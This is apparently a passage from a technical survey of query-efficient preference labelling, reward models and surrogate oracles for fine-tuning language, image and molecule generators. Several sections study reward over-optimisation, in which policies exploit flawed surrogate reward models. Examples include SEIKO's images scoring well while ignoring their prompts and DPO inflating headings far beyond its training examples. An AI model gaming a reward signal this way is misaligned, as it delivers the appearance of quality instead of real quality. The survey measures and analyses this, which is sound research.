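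The same simulated oracle labeled the training data and judged the finished policies on 1,000 new prompts, so its biases affect both the training and the evaluation. Asghari and colleagues say they don't intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results, and they leave out the size of the nudge, for example.

Human labelers would find it hard to keep up with this method. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes more than 300 rounds, while Lambert describes human data arriving in about six weekly batches. The periodic method would need eight rounds for 200,000 labels, but it doesn't select which pairs to label.

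### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can also use a reward model for most decisions and pass the doubtful ones to a better but slower judge, an approach called routing. Xu and colleagues built such a system from the pairwise reward model and the DeepSeek-R1 judge whose speeds they compared. They trained the reward model on 6,766 human comparisons. For each new pair it predicts a reward difference and computes an uncertainty

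u = √(1 + λ · φᵀ Σ φ)

where φ is a list of features describing the pair and λ is a scaling constant. Σ is the inverse of a matrix much like the Fisher information in D-optimal design, so u is close to 1 for pairs that resemble the training data and larger for unfamiliar ones. If u is above a threshold, the judge decides. Two equally good answers of a familiar kind don't trigger a call, because a judge can't remove that kind of uncertainty.

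Xu and colleagues compared this rule with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The table shows how often the combined system picked the better answer.

| Test set | Judge calls | Uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 274 (9%) | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 719 (24%) | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 1,270 (43%) | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 1,285 (11%) | 71.6% | 70.0% |
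| RM-Bench | 3,188 (27%) | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 5,270 (44%) | 81.9% | 77.1% |

On RewardBench, 274 well-chosen calls to the judge did as well as 1,270 random ones, and the evaluation took 245 seconds instead of 541, even though the judge takes longer on uncertain pairs. The saving was smaller on RM-Bench, where 3,188 chosen calls did slightly worse than 5,270 random ones.

They then used the system to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts. The policy generated four answers to each prompt, which makes six pairs. An answer's advantage was the average of its reward differences from the other three, whether those differences came from the reward model or the judge. The number of calls differed slightly between runs, for example 21,363 for uncertain pairs and 20,474 for random ones.

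| Share of pairs judged | Arena-Hard, uncertain | Arena-Hard, random | AlpacaEval 2, uncertain | AlpacaEval 2, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 6.5% | 28.9% | 26.5% | 26.3% | 25.7% |
| about 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% | 26.3% | 25.1% |
| about 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% | 26.5% | 26.0% |

Without the judge, the trained policy scored 28.1% on Arena-Hard and 25.4% on AlpacaEval 2. Uncertainty routing scored higher in every comparison in the table, but the margins are small and have no error bars. Two of the random-routing runs scored lower on Arena-Hard than the run without the judge, even though the judge is more accurate than the reward model. Either the results vary by a point or more from run to run, or mixing rewards from two sources can hurt performance.

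The system uses each of the judge's verdicts for one policy update and doesn't retrain the reward model on it, so similar pairs that come up later trigger more calls to the judge. Xu and colleagues suggest feeding the verdicts back into the reward model and sending the most uncertain pairs to people.

### Proxy reward models from a few expert scores

When the budget covers only a few hundred or a few thousand queries, most of the ranking has to come from a surrogate. Chen and colleagues tested whether that is better than training only on answers from the expert, a GPT model. Their surrogate, a language model they call a proxy, learned to imitate the expert by writing a short justification and a score from 0 to 5. With the same 1,700 expert scores, DPO on pairs labelled by the proxy improved Llama-2 7B by more than one percentage point on both AlpacaEval 2 and MMLU, a multiple-choice test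 of knowledge, while DPO on pairs labelled directly with the expert's scores gained less than 0.1 points.

The proxy also helped more when the expert scored the policy's own answers instead of answers written by people. In one variant, the proxy learned from scores for about 3,000 human-written answers. Most of these were good, so a balanced training set could use only 200 of them. This proxy improved the policy's MMLU result by 0.02 points, compared with 1.26 for a proxy trained on 1,700 scores of the policy's own answers. The difference on AlpacaEval 2 was smaller, 0.84 against 1.33.

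To choose what the expert would score, Chen and colleagues used coreset selection, which spreads the queries out. It picks a set S of examples that makes

max over i of min over j in S of ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖

as small as possible, where f(x) is the model's internal representation of an example. Every unscored example is then fairly close to a scored one. The rule doesn't need earlier answers from the expert, so a developer can choose all the queries at once, which suits slow human labelling.

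With 1,700 queries, coreset selection based on prompts gained 1.26 points on MMLU and 1.33 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 1.00 and 1.18 for random selection. The standard deviations over nine runs were between 0.25 and 0.57, so the advantage of coreset selection is uncertain. Using more queries didn't reliably help either. With 4,800 queries, random selection's gain rose to 1.20 on MMLU but fell to 0.86 on AlpacaEval 2, even though the proxy had become more accurate on held-out examples.

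### Dividing the labels between people and AI

An AI judge can label a whole dataset cheaply, leaving people to correct its mistakes, but they need a way to find those mistakes without checking every label. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty et al., 2025) trains a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and then looks for labels that conflict with the reward model's scores. If most labels are right, the reward model learns the general pattern and gives a lower score to an answer that was wrongly labeled better.

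The method sorts the pairs by how well the reward model's scores agree with the labels. It automatically reverses the labels that the scores contradict most strongly and sends the next group of pairs to people for labeling. The next reward model trains on four copies of every human label and on the AI labels that look most reliable, and the process repeats. The method used human labels for 6% of the pairs in a public dataset of chatbot answers and 7% in a public dataset of summaries.

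The table shows how often a policy trained with DPO beat the model it started from, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Training labels | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for every pair, partly reversed | 55.7% | 60.2% |
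| Original human labels for every pair | 51.0% | 59.4% |

Some of the "human" labels in these experiments were reversed after people chose them. The researchers trained a reward model on all the original labels, reversed the ones it contradicted (25% in the chatbot dataset and 20% in the summary dataset), and treated the result as the truth in every experiment. This may have removed real errors, as the last two rows suggest. But it also made the labels easier for another reward model to predict, and it required a complete set of human labels, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

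Part of the gain comes from adding extra copies of human labels and filtering AI labels, rather than from the choice of pairs. With GPT-4o mini as the AI labeller, the reward model's accuracy on the chatbot data rose from 75.0% to 87.7% after five rounds, but only to 75.8% without those two steps. The paper describes its random baseline as only mixing human and AI labels, so a fairer test of selection would give random pairs the same copying and filtering.

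Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a group of people with different tastes, some of whom an AI imitates better than others. Suppose the AI predicts that a person will prefer answer A with probability p, and the average prediction of three stronger models is μ. The estimated error of the AI's label is

μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If p is 0.9 and μ is 0.3, this is 0.57. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25, and if both are 0.9, it is 0.09. The rule therefore favours confident predictions that are probably wrong over uncertain ones. Muldrew's margin rule also targets confident mistakes, but without a second estimate to compare against.

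Their method, WAPA (welfare-aware preference acquisition), also weights each query by the person it concerns. In the main setting, someone whose labels have an accuracy score of 0.77 gets about 1.6 times the weight of someone at 0.87. The developer can also give a chosen group extra weight. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a random tenth of the people, without also favouring those with poor labels, more than a third of the queries went to that tenth.

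With true labels for the 20% of comparisons chosen by WAPA and AI labels for the rest, DPO recovered 75% to 86% of the improvement gained from using true labels throughout. Choosing by the AI's entropy recovered 40% to 49%, and BAL-PM, which combines disagreement between models with variety among prompts, recovered 50% to 59%. The underlying scores differed little, with WAPA 0.3 to 0.5 points ahead of BAL-PM. The preferences were synthetic and came from written profiles, not real people. When 13 human raters ranked answers by how well they suited a profile, WAPA's average rank was 2.30, compared with 2.31 for training on all true labels and 2.75 for random choice, where lower is better.

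*DIAL* (2026) uses a few human comparisons to calibrate the votes of up to 21 AI judges. Adjusting the judges' consensus with these comparisons made little difference when AI votes were plentiful, but helped more when they were scarce. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows how to split a budget between correct answers and human choices between AI outputs, though for statistical estimation rather than fine-tuning.

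The training method also affects how much harm the surrogate's errors do. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trains a small classifier on a language model's internal activations for a few labelled pairs, then uses it to label the rest. In a small human evaluation, IPO, a relative of DPO, did better with the classifier's labels than with 50,000 original labels, about 100 times as many as the classifier had learned from. DPO was more sensitive to wrong labels and did worse with the classifier's labels than with the originals.

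### When the policy moves beyond the surrogate's data

A surrogate learns from answers given by an earlier version of the policy. Fine-tuning then changes the policy, so the surrogate has to score answers unlike any in its training data. This is a common cause of over-optimisation, and labelling more answers from the earlier policy may not fix it.

Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones after that, but the reward model can only learn a straight line. If all the labelled answers have 50 to 150 words, the line slopes upward. A million more labels in that range would leave the slope the same, and a policy trained on it will soon write 500-word answers. Labels on answers of 300 to 500 words would make the line slope downward, which is correct for the answers the policy now gives.

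Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a general version of this. A reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly will settle on the best fit for the old policy's answers, even with unlimited data, and that generally isn't the best fit for the new policy's answers. Their remedy reuses the old labels. It retrains the reward model with each comparison weighted by

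w = [π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x)] / [π₁(y₁|x) · π₁(y₂|x)]

where π is the current policy and π₁ is the one that wrote the answers. If both answers have become three times as likely, the comparison counts nine times as much. No new queries are necessary, but the method can't help with answers that the old policy almost never wrote.

Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as both the simulated oracle and the final judge. On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after PPO with two corrections of the reward model. Each figure is an average over three runs.

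Much of this gain may come from moving the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy, which they also did after each correction. In a separate single-run test, that change alone raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding one correction of the reward model raised it to 68.6%, and a second to 71.7%. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, they raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns even a ratio of e^100 into about 1.1.

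Fresh queries correct the surrogate more directly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of labelling and training. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, a simulated oracle with 7 billion parameters chose between the answers, and a new reward model with 70 million parameters learned from the choices. PPO then trained a policy with 410 million parameters against that reward model. Most settings were repeated eight times.

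In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the policy reached a KL divergence of around 200 from its starting point. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive even at high divergences, and the surrogate's scores were much closer to the oracle's. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. But a reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse, even though it had no more data than the first round's model. Using newer comparisons therefore helped even without a larger dataset, and a larger dataset helped further.

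The reward model's uncertainty, u, can indicate when to request new labels. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, u was higher on average for the two unfamiliar test sets than for data like the reward model's training set, and the reward model made more mistakes on the pairs with high u. A developer could measure u on the policy's latest answers and request new labels when it rises, rather than on a fixed schedule.

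Waiting too long to collect new labels can do harm because they don't necessarily repair a policy that has already exploited the old reward model. When Wolf and colleagues continued each round from the previous policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarting every round from the original fine-tuned model gave the best results. This means repeating the policy training, but the new reward model can still be trained on all the labels.

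## Fixed query budgets in image, protein and molecule generation

The reward oracle may be a laboratory measurement or a slow simulation in chemistry and biology, or a person's judgment in image generation. A chemist who can make only 500 measurements cannot use a method that needs 10,000, so researchers in these fields often fix the query budget in advance and compare what each method achieves within it.

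Many possible outputs are also useless. There are 20^237, or about 10^308, possible sequences of 237 amino acids, and very few would fold into anything stable. A generator trained on real proteins mostly produces plausible sequences, but fine-tuning can make its outputs less plausible. Each invalid design then uses up a query and reveals little about the good ones.

### Training the generator to make outputs worth querying

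Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, designed a method called SEIKO for this setting. It fine-tunes diffusion models, generators that work by removing noise, as Stable Diffusion does. Each query is a score for one output. A round has three steps:

1. Sample a batch of outputs from the current model and have the oracle score them.
2. Train a surrogate reward model r̂ on all the scores so far, along with a bonus ĝ that is larger where the surrogate is less certain.
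3. Fine-tune the diffusion model on the surrogate and the bonus, without any queries.

Step 3 looks for the distribution p that maximises

E[r̂(x) + ĝ(x)] − α · KL(p ‖ p₀) − β · KL(p ‖ pᵢ₋₁)

where p₀ is the original model and pᵢ₋₁ is the model from the previous round. The α term keeps the outputs realistic. The β term limits how far the model can move before the oracle has scored another batch.

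SEIKO's bonus makes unfamiliar outputs more likely in the next batch, and the oracle scores the whole batch. The rules for choosing comparisons instead pick from a pool of outputs that have already been generated.

Uehara and colleagues tested two kinds of bonus. The UCB version calculates ĝ from the surrogate's last-layer features, using the same measure of missing data as APPO. The bootstrap version trains several reward networks on random resamples of the data and uses their highest prediction, so it needs no separate bonus.

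The exact solution of step 3 is

pᵢ(x) ∝ exp( (r̂(x) + ĝ(x)) / (α + β) ) · pᵢ₋₁(x)^(β/(α+β)) · p₀(x)^(α/(α+β))

Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.4, and designs A and B are equally likely under both earlier models. The surrogate predicts a reward of 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, and their bonuses are 0.05 and 0.3. The totals are 0.75 for A and 0.9 for B, so B becomes e^(0.15/0.5), or 1.35, times as likely as A, despite its lower predicted reward. Once the oracle has scored designs like B, B's bonus shrinks, and B stays more likely than A only if those scores were good.

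Suppose design C is physically impossible, and both earlier models give it a probability a million times lower than A's. Even if the surrogate wrongly gives C a total of 1.9, the update multiplies its odds relative to A by only 10, so C remains 100,000 times less likely. An output with zero probability under the original model keeps zero probability in every round.

### What the regret bound promises

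Uehara and colleagues measure a model's value as J(p) = E[r(x)] − α · KL(p ‖ p₀), where r is the true reward. They prove that for any competing model π, after K rounds,

J(π) − average of J(pᵢ) ≤ (2/K) · Σ E[ĝᵢ(x)]

with each x drawn from that round's model. The left side is the regret, the average shortfall compared with π. The bound works because an overrated design becomes more likely, the oracle scores it, and the surrogate corrects its mistake. The models can therefore fall far short only while the surrogate is still uncertain about the designs they produce.

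If the reward is a linear function of d features, the right side is of order d/√K, leaving out constants and logarithms, so quadrupling the number of queries halves it. With 2,000 queries, one per round, d/√K is 0.22 for 10 features and 2.2 for 100. Rewards in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 2.2 guarantees nothing.

The proof assumes that ĝ bounds the surrogate's error on realistic outputs and that fine-tuning finds the exact solution in every round. It also sets β to α(i − 1), so β grows each round, whereas the paper lists a single value of β for each protein and molecule task.

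### SEIKO on proteins, molecules and images

All three tests used simulated oracles and four rounds. For proteins, the oracle was a small neural network trained on brightness measurements of green fluorescent protein variants. For molecules, it was a model of QED, a formula for how much a molecule resembles known drugs. For images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, it was a network trained on more than 400,000 human ratings, from 1 to 10, of how attractive images look. The protein and molecule figures are averages over ten runs.

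| Method | Proteins, 2,000 scores | Molecules, 10,000 scores | Images, 15,360 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch from the original model, then fine-tuning | 3.66 | 0.82 | 7.22 |
| One batch, then steering without fine-tuning | 3.62 | 0.73 | 5.78 |
| Online PPO | 3.63 | 0.76 | 6.13 |
| Four rounds, "greedy" | 3.62 | 0.72 | 6.24 |
| SEIKO, UCB | 3.84 | 0.86 | 8.17 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 3.87 | 0.88 | 7.77 |

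SEIKO had the highest average reward in every test. The greedy method also collected its scores in four rounds, but without the bonus or the β penalty. It did worse than a single batch in all three tests, by almost a point on images. Collecting scores in rounds therefore didn't help by itself.

The greedy method also produced the least varied molecules, which suggests that it moved too quickly toward molecules the surrogate overrated and then used its queries on them. Wolf and colleagues saw something similar with language models, where a policy that had exploited one reward model didn't recover when training continued with a new one.

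The greedy baseline removes two parts of SEIKO at once, so the comparison can't show which one matters. The settings for the UCB version suggest that the β penalty was responsible for much of the gain. The printed formula caps the bonus at 0.002, and β was 0.01 for proteins. If the code follows the formula, the bonus could raise a protein's relative probability by at most 22% per round, while a difference of 0.1 in predicted reward would change it by a factor of about 22,000.

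The protein search covered a narrow range of sequences. Two sequences from the same fine-tuned model differed on average by only two or three edits across 237 positions. The oracle was a model fitted to earlier measurements, so a laboratory would still have to confirm that the designs are brighter.

Uehara and colleagues mention RAFT as related work but didn't include it as a baseline, so they didn't test using the same 15,360 scores to rank images and train on the best. RAFT's own image test used other prompts and a smaller image size, so its scores don't show how it would have done in their experiment. PPO is a weak substitute because it uses a query for every output it learns from, and 2,000 queries is a very small budget for it.

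The schedule would suit slow oracles because the scores would arrive in four batches, whereas Google DeepMind's loop for Gemma updates after every 64 answers. With human raters, the image run would cost about $15,000 at Lambert's price and take 192 hours of rating at 45 seconds per image.

### High scores for images that ignore the prompt

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, repeated the image test with the same number of queries per round. Their method, SQDF, keeps SEIKO's surrogate and bonuses but changes how the diffusion model learns from them.

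SEIKO generates a complete image and passes the surrogate's gradient back through many denoising steps. SQDF takes a partly denoised image, lets the policy remove a little more noise, and has a second network predict the finished image in a single jump. The surrogate scores that prediction, and the gradient updates only the one denoising step. The loss is

−γ^(t−1) · r̂(predicted image) + α · KL(policy's step ‖ original model's step)

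where t is the number of steps left. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the reward counts less than 1% as much in the first step as in the last, because predictions from nearly pure noise are unreliable. SQDF also stores earlier images and trains on them again.

The table gives averages over three runs. ImageReward, which wasn't used in training, measures how well an image suits its prompt. The last column measures how much the images differ from one another.

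| Method | Attractiveness score | ImageReward | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO, UCB | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF, UCB | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| SQDF, bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

The bootstrap versions of SQDF and SEIKO differ by 0.07 in the score they were trained to raise, less than the variation between runs. SQDF is clearly better at keeping images matched to their prompts. SEIKO's high scores came partly from over-optimisation, and the original experiment had no measure that would have revealed this.

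SQDF and SEIKO had equal query budgets, but SQDF ran 20 updates per round and SEIKO ran five. At 490 seconds per update, SQDF's 80 updates would take about 11 hours on two graphics processors, which is little compared with 192 hours of human rating. The KL penalty settings also differed, and Kang and colleagues took SEIKO's from its published code. A stronger penalty might have kept SEIKO's images closer to their prompts. The UCB version of SEIKO scored 0.68 lower in this comparison than in its original test, which is more than the difference between SEIKO and SQDF.

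### Selecting partly denoised samples

Ranking methods can also take advantage of the denoising process. Anil and colleagues, who proved that selecting samples acts like a KL penalty, use the name GRAFT for RAFT-style training on selected outputs. Their new method, P-GRAFT, changes what the model learns from each one:

1. Generate outputs and save a partly denoised version of each.
2. Score the finished outputs and select the best, as in RAFT.
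3. Train on the saved, partly denoised versions of the selected outputs.
4. To generate a new output, use the fine-tuned model down to that noise level and the original model for the remaining steps.

A higher noise level makes selection less reliable, because noisier versions predict the final score less accurately, but it also makes the distribution simpler and easier to learn. Anil and colleagues consider the squared difference between the ideal denoising direction at each noise level and the direction for pure noise. They prove that the total of this difference over noise levels above t is at most e^(−2t)/(1 − e^(−2t)) times the total below t, which is 16% at t = 1.

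They also measured how early the final score becomes predictable. For images, 90% of the variance in the score was determined with a quarter of the steps left, and 80% with half left. For molecules, only 37% was determined with a quarter left, and 2% with half left. P-GRAFT should therefore work from an earlier point on images than on molecules.

The image experiment fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 1,600 prompts, using VQAScore, a model that scores how well an image matches its prompt. The original model scored 66.3 out of 100 in these runs.

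| Images kept per prompt | Total scores | GRAFT | P-GRAFT, original model does the last half | P-GRAFT, original model does the last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 6,400 | 69.4 | 70.3 | not reported |
| Best of 100 | 160,000 | 71.2 | 71.0 | 71.8 |
| Best 25 of 100 | 160,000 | 70.0 | 70.6 | 71.4 |

Leaving the last quarter to the original model gave the best results. The gain over GRAFT was 0.6 points when one image was kept and 1.4 points when 25 were kept. The number of scores mattered surprisingly little. With the original model doing the last half, best-of-4 achieved 86% of the gain of best-of-100 with one twenty-fifth of the scores. At a dollar per score, moving from best-of-4 to best-of-100 would add 0.7 points and cost more than $150,000.

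DDPO, the reinforcement learning method that RAFT matched with far less training time, used 16,000 scores on the same prompts and finished slightly worse than the original model. Adding a KL penalty and a running average reward for each prompt kept training from collapsing, but the improvement remained small. VQAScore was used both to select the training images and to evaluate the results, so these tests could miss the kind of over-optimisation that Kang and colleagues found in SEIKO.

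Most of GRAFT's gain came from the early denoising steps. When the original model did the first three quarters of the steps and the fine-tuned model did only the last quarter, the score was 67.1, 0.7 above the starting point. SQDF gives the early steps very little reward signal and still reached high scores. The difference probably comes from the oracle. Early steps fix the objects and their arrangement, which determine whether an image matches its prompt, while an attractiveness score can also depend on color and texture.

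For molecules, the goal was to increase the share that were stable according to RDKit, a chemistry program. The reward was 1 for a stable molecule and 0 for an unstable one, and training used each distinct stable molecule only once per round. Without that rule, the model soon produced the same few molecules over and over.

| Training | Molecules checked | Stable molecules |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.5% |
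| GRAFT | 2.9 million | 90.8% |
| P-GRAFT, original model does the last half | 330,000 | 90.5% |
| P-GRAFT, original model does the last quarter | 330,000 | 92.6% |

When the original model handled the last quarter of generation, P-GRAFT reduced the share of unstable molecules by about a fifth. GRAFT used nine times as many queries and gained almost nothing. P-GRAFT failed when the original model handled the last half, as expected, because only 2% of the variance is settled by the halfway point. These results used an extra correction step during generation. Without it, GRAFT did better, raising stability from 84.0% to 87.1%, while P-GRAFT reached 88.4%. Even the smaller query budget is possible only because RDKit checks molecules with very little computation.

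### 10,000 calls per method

Many papers on molecule design didn't report how many oracle calls (requests to score a molecule) their methods needed. Gao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency Matters*, created the Practical Molecular Optimization (PMO) benchmark to compare these methods fairly. They ran 25 methods five times on each of 23 tasks, with 10,000 calls per run. PMO's oracles are programs that return a score from 0 to 1, such as a predictor of whether a molecule blocks a disease target.

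The main measure is the average score of the ten best molecules found so far, averaged over the whole budget. With a budget of 10,000 calls, a method that jumps from 0 to 0.8 after 1,000 calls and stays there gets 0.72, while one that makes the same jump after 5,000 calls gets 0.40.

Hill climbing, which is RAFT without a prompt, fine-tunes the generator on the highest-scoring molecules. Bayesian optimisation instead fits a surrogate model that predicts a molecule's score and the uncertainty of that prediction, then uses an acquisition rule to select which molecules to score next. In one version, GP BO, a genetic algorithm searches for molecules with high acquisition values.

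| Method | Approach | Rank over the whole budget | Rank by best final molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINVENT | reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 |
| Graph GA | genetic algorithm | 2 | 3 |
| GP BO | Bayesian optimisation | 4 | 6 |
| Hill climbing | fine-tuning on top-ranked molecules | 6 | 2 |
| MolPAL | surrogate chooses from a fixed library | 13 | 13 |
| Random screening | random choice from the same library | 19 | 18 |

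GP BO found good molecules sooner, but hill climbing eventually found a better one. Over the whole budget, GP BO's results on the 23 tasks totaled 13.2, compared with 12.2 for hill climbing, and GP BO did better on 16 of the tasks. The table shows the best hill-climbing method, which writes molecules as text. Three other hill-climbing methods ranked 9th, 12th and 14th.

REINVENT beat both, with a total of 14.2. It uses the same kind of text-writing network as the best hill-climbing method, so its training rule probably explains most of the difference. The difference resembles the gap Chaudhry found between GRPO and training on correct answers alone. REINVENT also needed retuning for a small budget, and its best setting was far from what its developers had recommended.

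Adding a surrogate gave mixed results. MolPAL clearly beat random screening. GP BO, which adds a surrogate to Graph GA, did better than Graph GA on 12 tasks but worse in total. GFlowNet is a generator trained to produce molecules in proportion to their reward. GFlowNet-AL, which adds active learning to it, did worse on almost every task. Gao, Fu and colleagues conclude that GP BO's main limitation was the quality of its surrogate. Every method started with no scored molecules, so an inaccurate surrogate could misdirect the early queries. A laboratory with data from earlier projects could train a better surrogate at the start.

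None of the 25 methods adds a surrogate to REINVENT. A developer could add one by having REINVENT generate a large batch of molecules, using an acquisition rule to choose a few for the oracle to score, and training REINVENT on those scores and the surrogate's predictions for the rest. REINVENT already uses its queries well, so the surrogate would have to be more accurate than GFlowNet-AL's to improve REINVENT's results.

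Methods that build molecules atom by atom or token by token from a single starting point were the least efficient, partly because they used many calls on molecules that were unstable or impossible to make. But REINVENT's total fell from 14.2 to 13.5 when it used SELFIES, a notation designed so that every string describes a valid molecule. By then, language models had learned the ordinary notation well enough to make few mistakes.

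Luck also had a large effect on the results. On a task that predicts activity against the protein JNK3, GP BO averaged 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.16 between runs, while REINVENT averaged 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.02. On another task, REINVENT averaged 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.36, as one success and four complete failures would give. A laboratory that can do only one run may prefer a consistent method to one with a slightly higher average.

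### Budgets of 100 calls or fewer

None of the 25 methods could solve more than a few easy PMO tasks with only a few hundred calls. QED, the score used in SEIKO's molecule test, is one of those easy tasks, since even random sampling can find a molecule with the highest possible score. SEIKO's goal was harder because it was to raise the average score of everything the model generates, but a chemist usually needs only a few good molecules.

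Later studies have tried much smaller budgets by starting with more knowledge. *Conditional Latent Space Molecular Scaffold Optimization for Accelerated Molecular Design* (2024) allows 100 calls on 20 of the tasks and edits existing molecules while preserving their core structure. This makes the search space much smaller, but it excludes good molecules with a completely different core. Some of the comparison methods were designed for much larger budgets, so their results at 100 calls may understate what they can do.

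*SEISMO* (2026) uses a language model agent that proposes molecules, receives their scores and tries again, for at most 50 rounds. In one version the prompt describes the goal, and in the other the agent receives only the scores. Its best score after 50 rounds is then held fixed while the other methods continue. If a run makes one call per round, that score counts for 99.5% of a 10,000-call budget, so the PMO measure strongly favors finding high-scoring molecules early.

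The model may have seen that guess in training, because the PMO tasks are public and the target in several of them is a known drug or something close to it. *SEISMO* therefore includes a baseline in which the model proposes molecules without any feedback. The baseline score reflects what the model learned in training, and any improvement over it comes from the queries. A new laboratory target would be a better test, because its best molecules wouldn't be in the training data.

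## Direct tests of selective querying against random choice and full ranking

Two studies from 2026 compared selective querying with random choice on language models and reached different conclusions. Melikidze and colleagues found that one well-chosen pair per prompt worked much better than a random pair, and about as well as ranking all 30 candidates. *Random Is Hard to Beat* found no consistent benefit from selection, and selection made each round of training about 20 times slower.

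### Thirty models and one pair per prompt

Melikidze and colleagues had 30 open-weight models answer each of about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The models came from 12 families and had 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. For each prompt, each method picked two of the 30 answers, and an AI judge, Qwen 3 235B, scored them from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as truthfulness. The answer with the higher average became the preferred one.

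The selective rules used a surrogate of 20 small networks on top of a frozen public reward model, and the networks were retrained after every 64 prompts. Training penalised scores that drifted from zero, which limits the false uncertainty that such drift can cause in DeltaUCB and InfoMax.

Two of the rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, picked pairs of answers whose quality could plausibly differ by a lot. DRTS used random draws to find them, and DeltaUCB used confidence bounds. Three others (InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB) came from research on duelling bandits, the problem of finding the best of several options through comparisons. MaxMinLCB picked the answer with the highest worst-case chance of winning, then the opponent most likely to beat it.

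Four methods didn't use a surrogate:

- Random choice picked any two answers.
- Full ranking scored all 30 answers and paired the best with the worst.
- UltraFeedback's own rule scored four random answers and paired the best with a random one of the other three.
- Size pairing always preferred the answer from Qwen 3 32B to the one from Qwen 3 0.6B, without asking the judge.

Each method supplied pairs for fine-tuning the same model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with DPO and for training a separate reward model. The table shows the gains on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy's average, which started at 0.506, covers GSM8K, TruthfulQA, AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The reward model's score on RewardBench 2 started at 0.290.

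| Method | Answers scored per prompt | Policy, average gain | Policy, without AlpacaEval 2 | Reward model, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.278 |
| Best of four with a random other | 4 | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.287 |
| Best with worst of 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.052 | 0.318 |
| Large model over small | 0 | 0.137 | 0.077 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.224 |
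| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.067 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 for the policy and 0.02 for the reward model as significant. By that standard, DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random pair selection on both measures, and slightly beat full ranking on the policy while using one-fifteenth as many scores.

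All three duelling-bandit rules did worse than random choice. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good answers, but they often paired two good ones, which left DPO little contrast to learn from. InfoMax mostly picked answers from small, older models. The large recent models nearly always scored close to 5, so the surrogate's predictions were most uncertain for the weaker ones.

Collecting more scores didn't help when it didn't widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers. The best-of-four rule used twice as many scores as random choice and gained slightly less. Its preferred answers averaged 4.75 and its rejected ones 3.81, compared with 4.52 and 3.56 for random pairs. Both averages were higher, but the gap between them was almost the same.

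### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Size pairing comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). They proposed that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if it could already write better ones itself. They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in an answer, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

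| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the answers, so it wrote fewer headings. DPO trained it to produce more headings, and it went far beyond both examples, making nearly every word a heading. The experiment therefore shows a risk of training on differences, because nothing in the pair indicates where to stop.

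The effect on general quality was much smaller. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter model, and its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 63.2, and supervised fine-tuning on the 8B model's own answers lowered it to 62.7.

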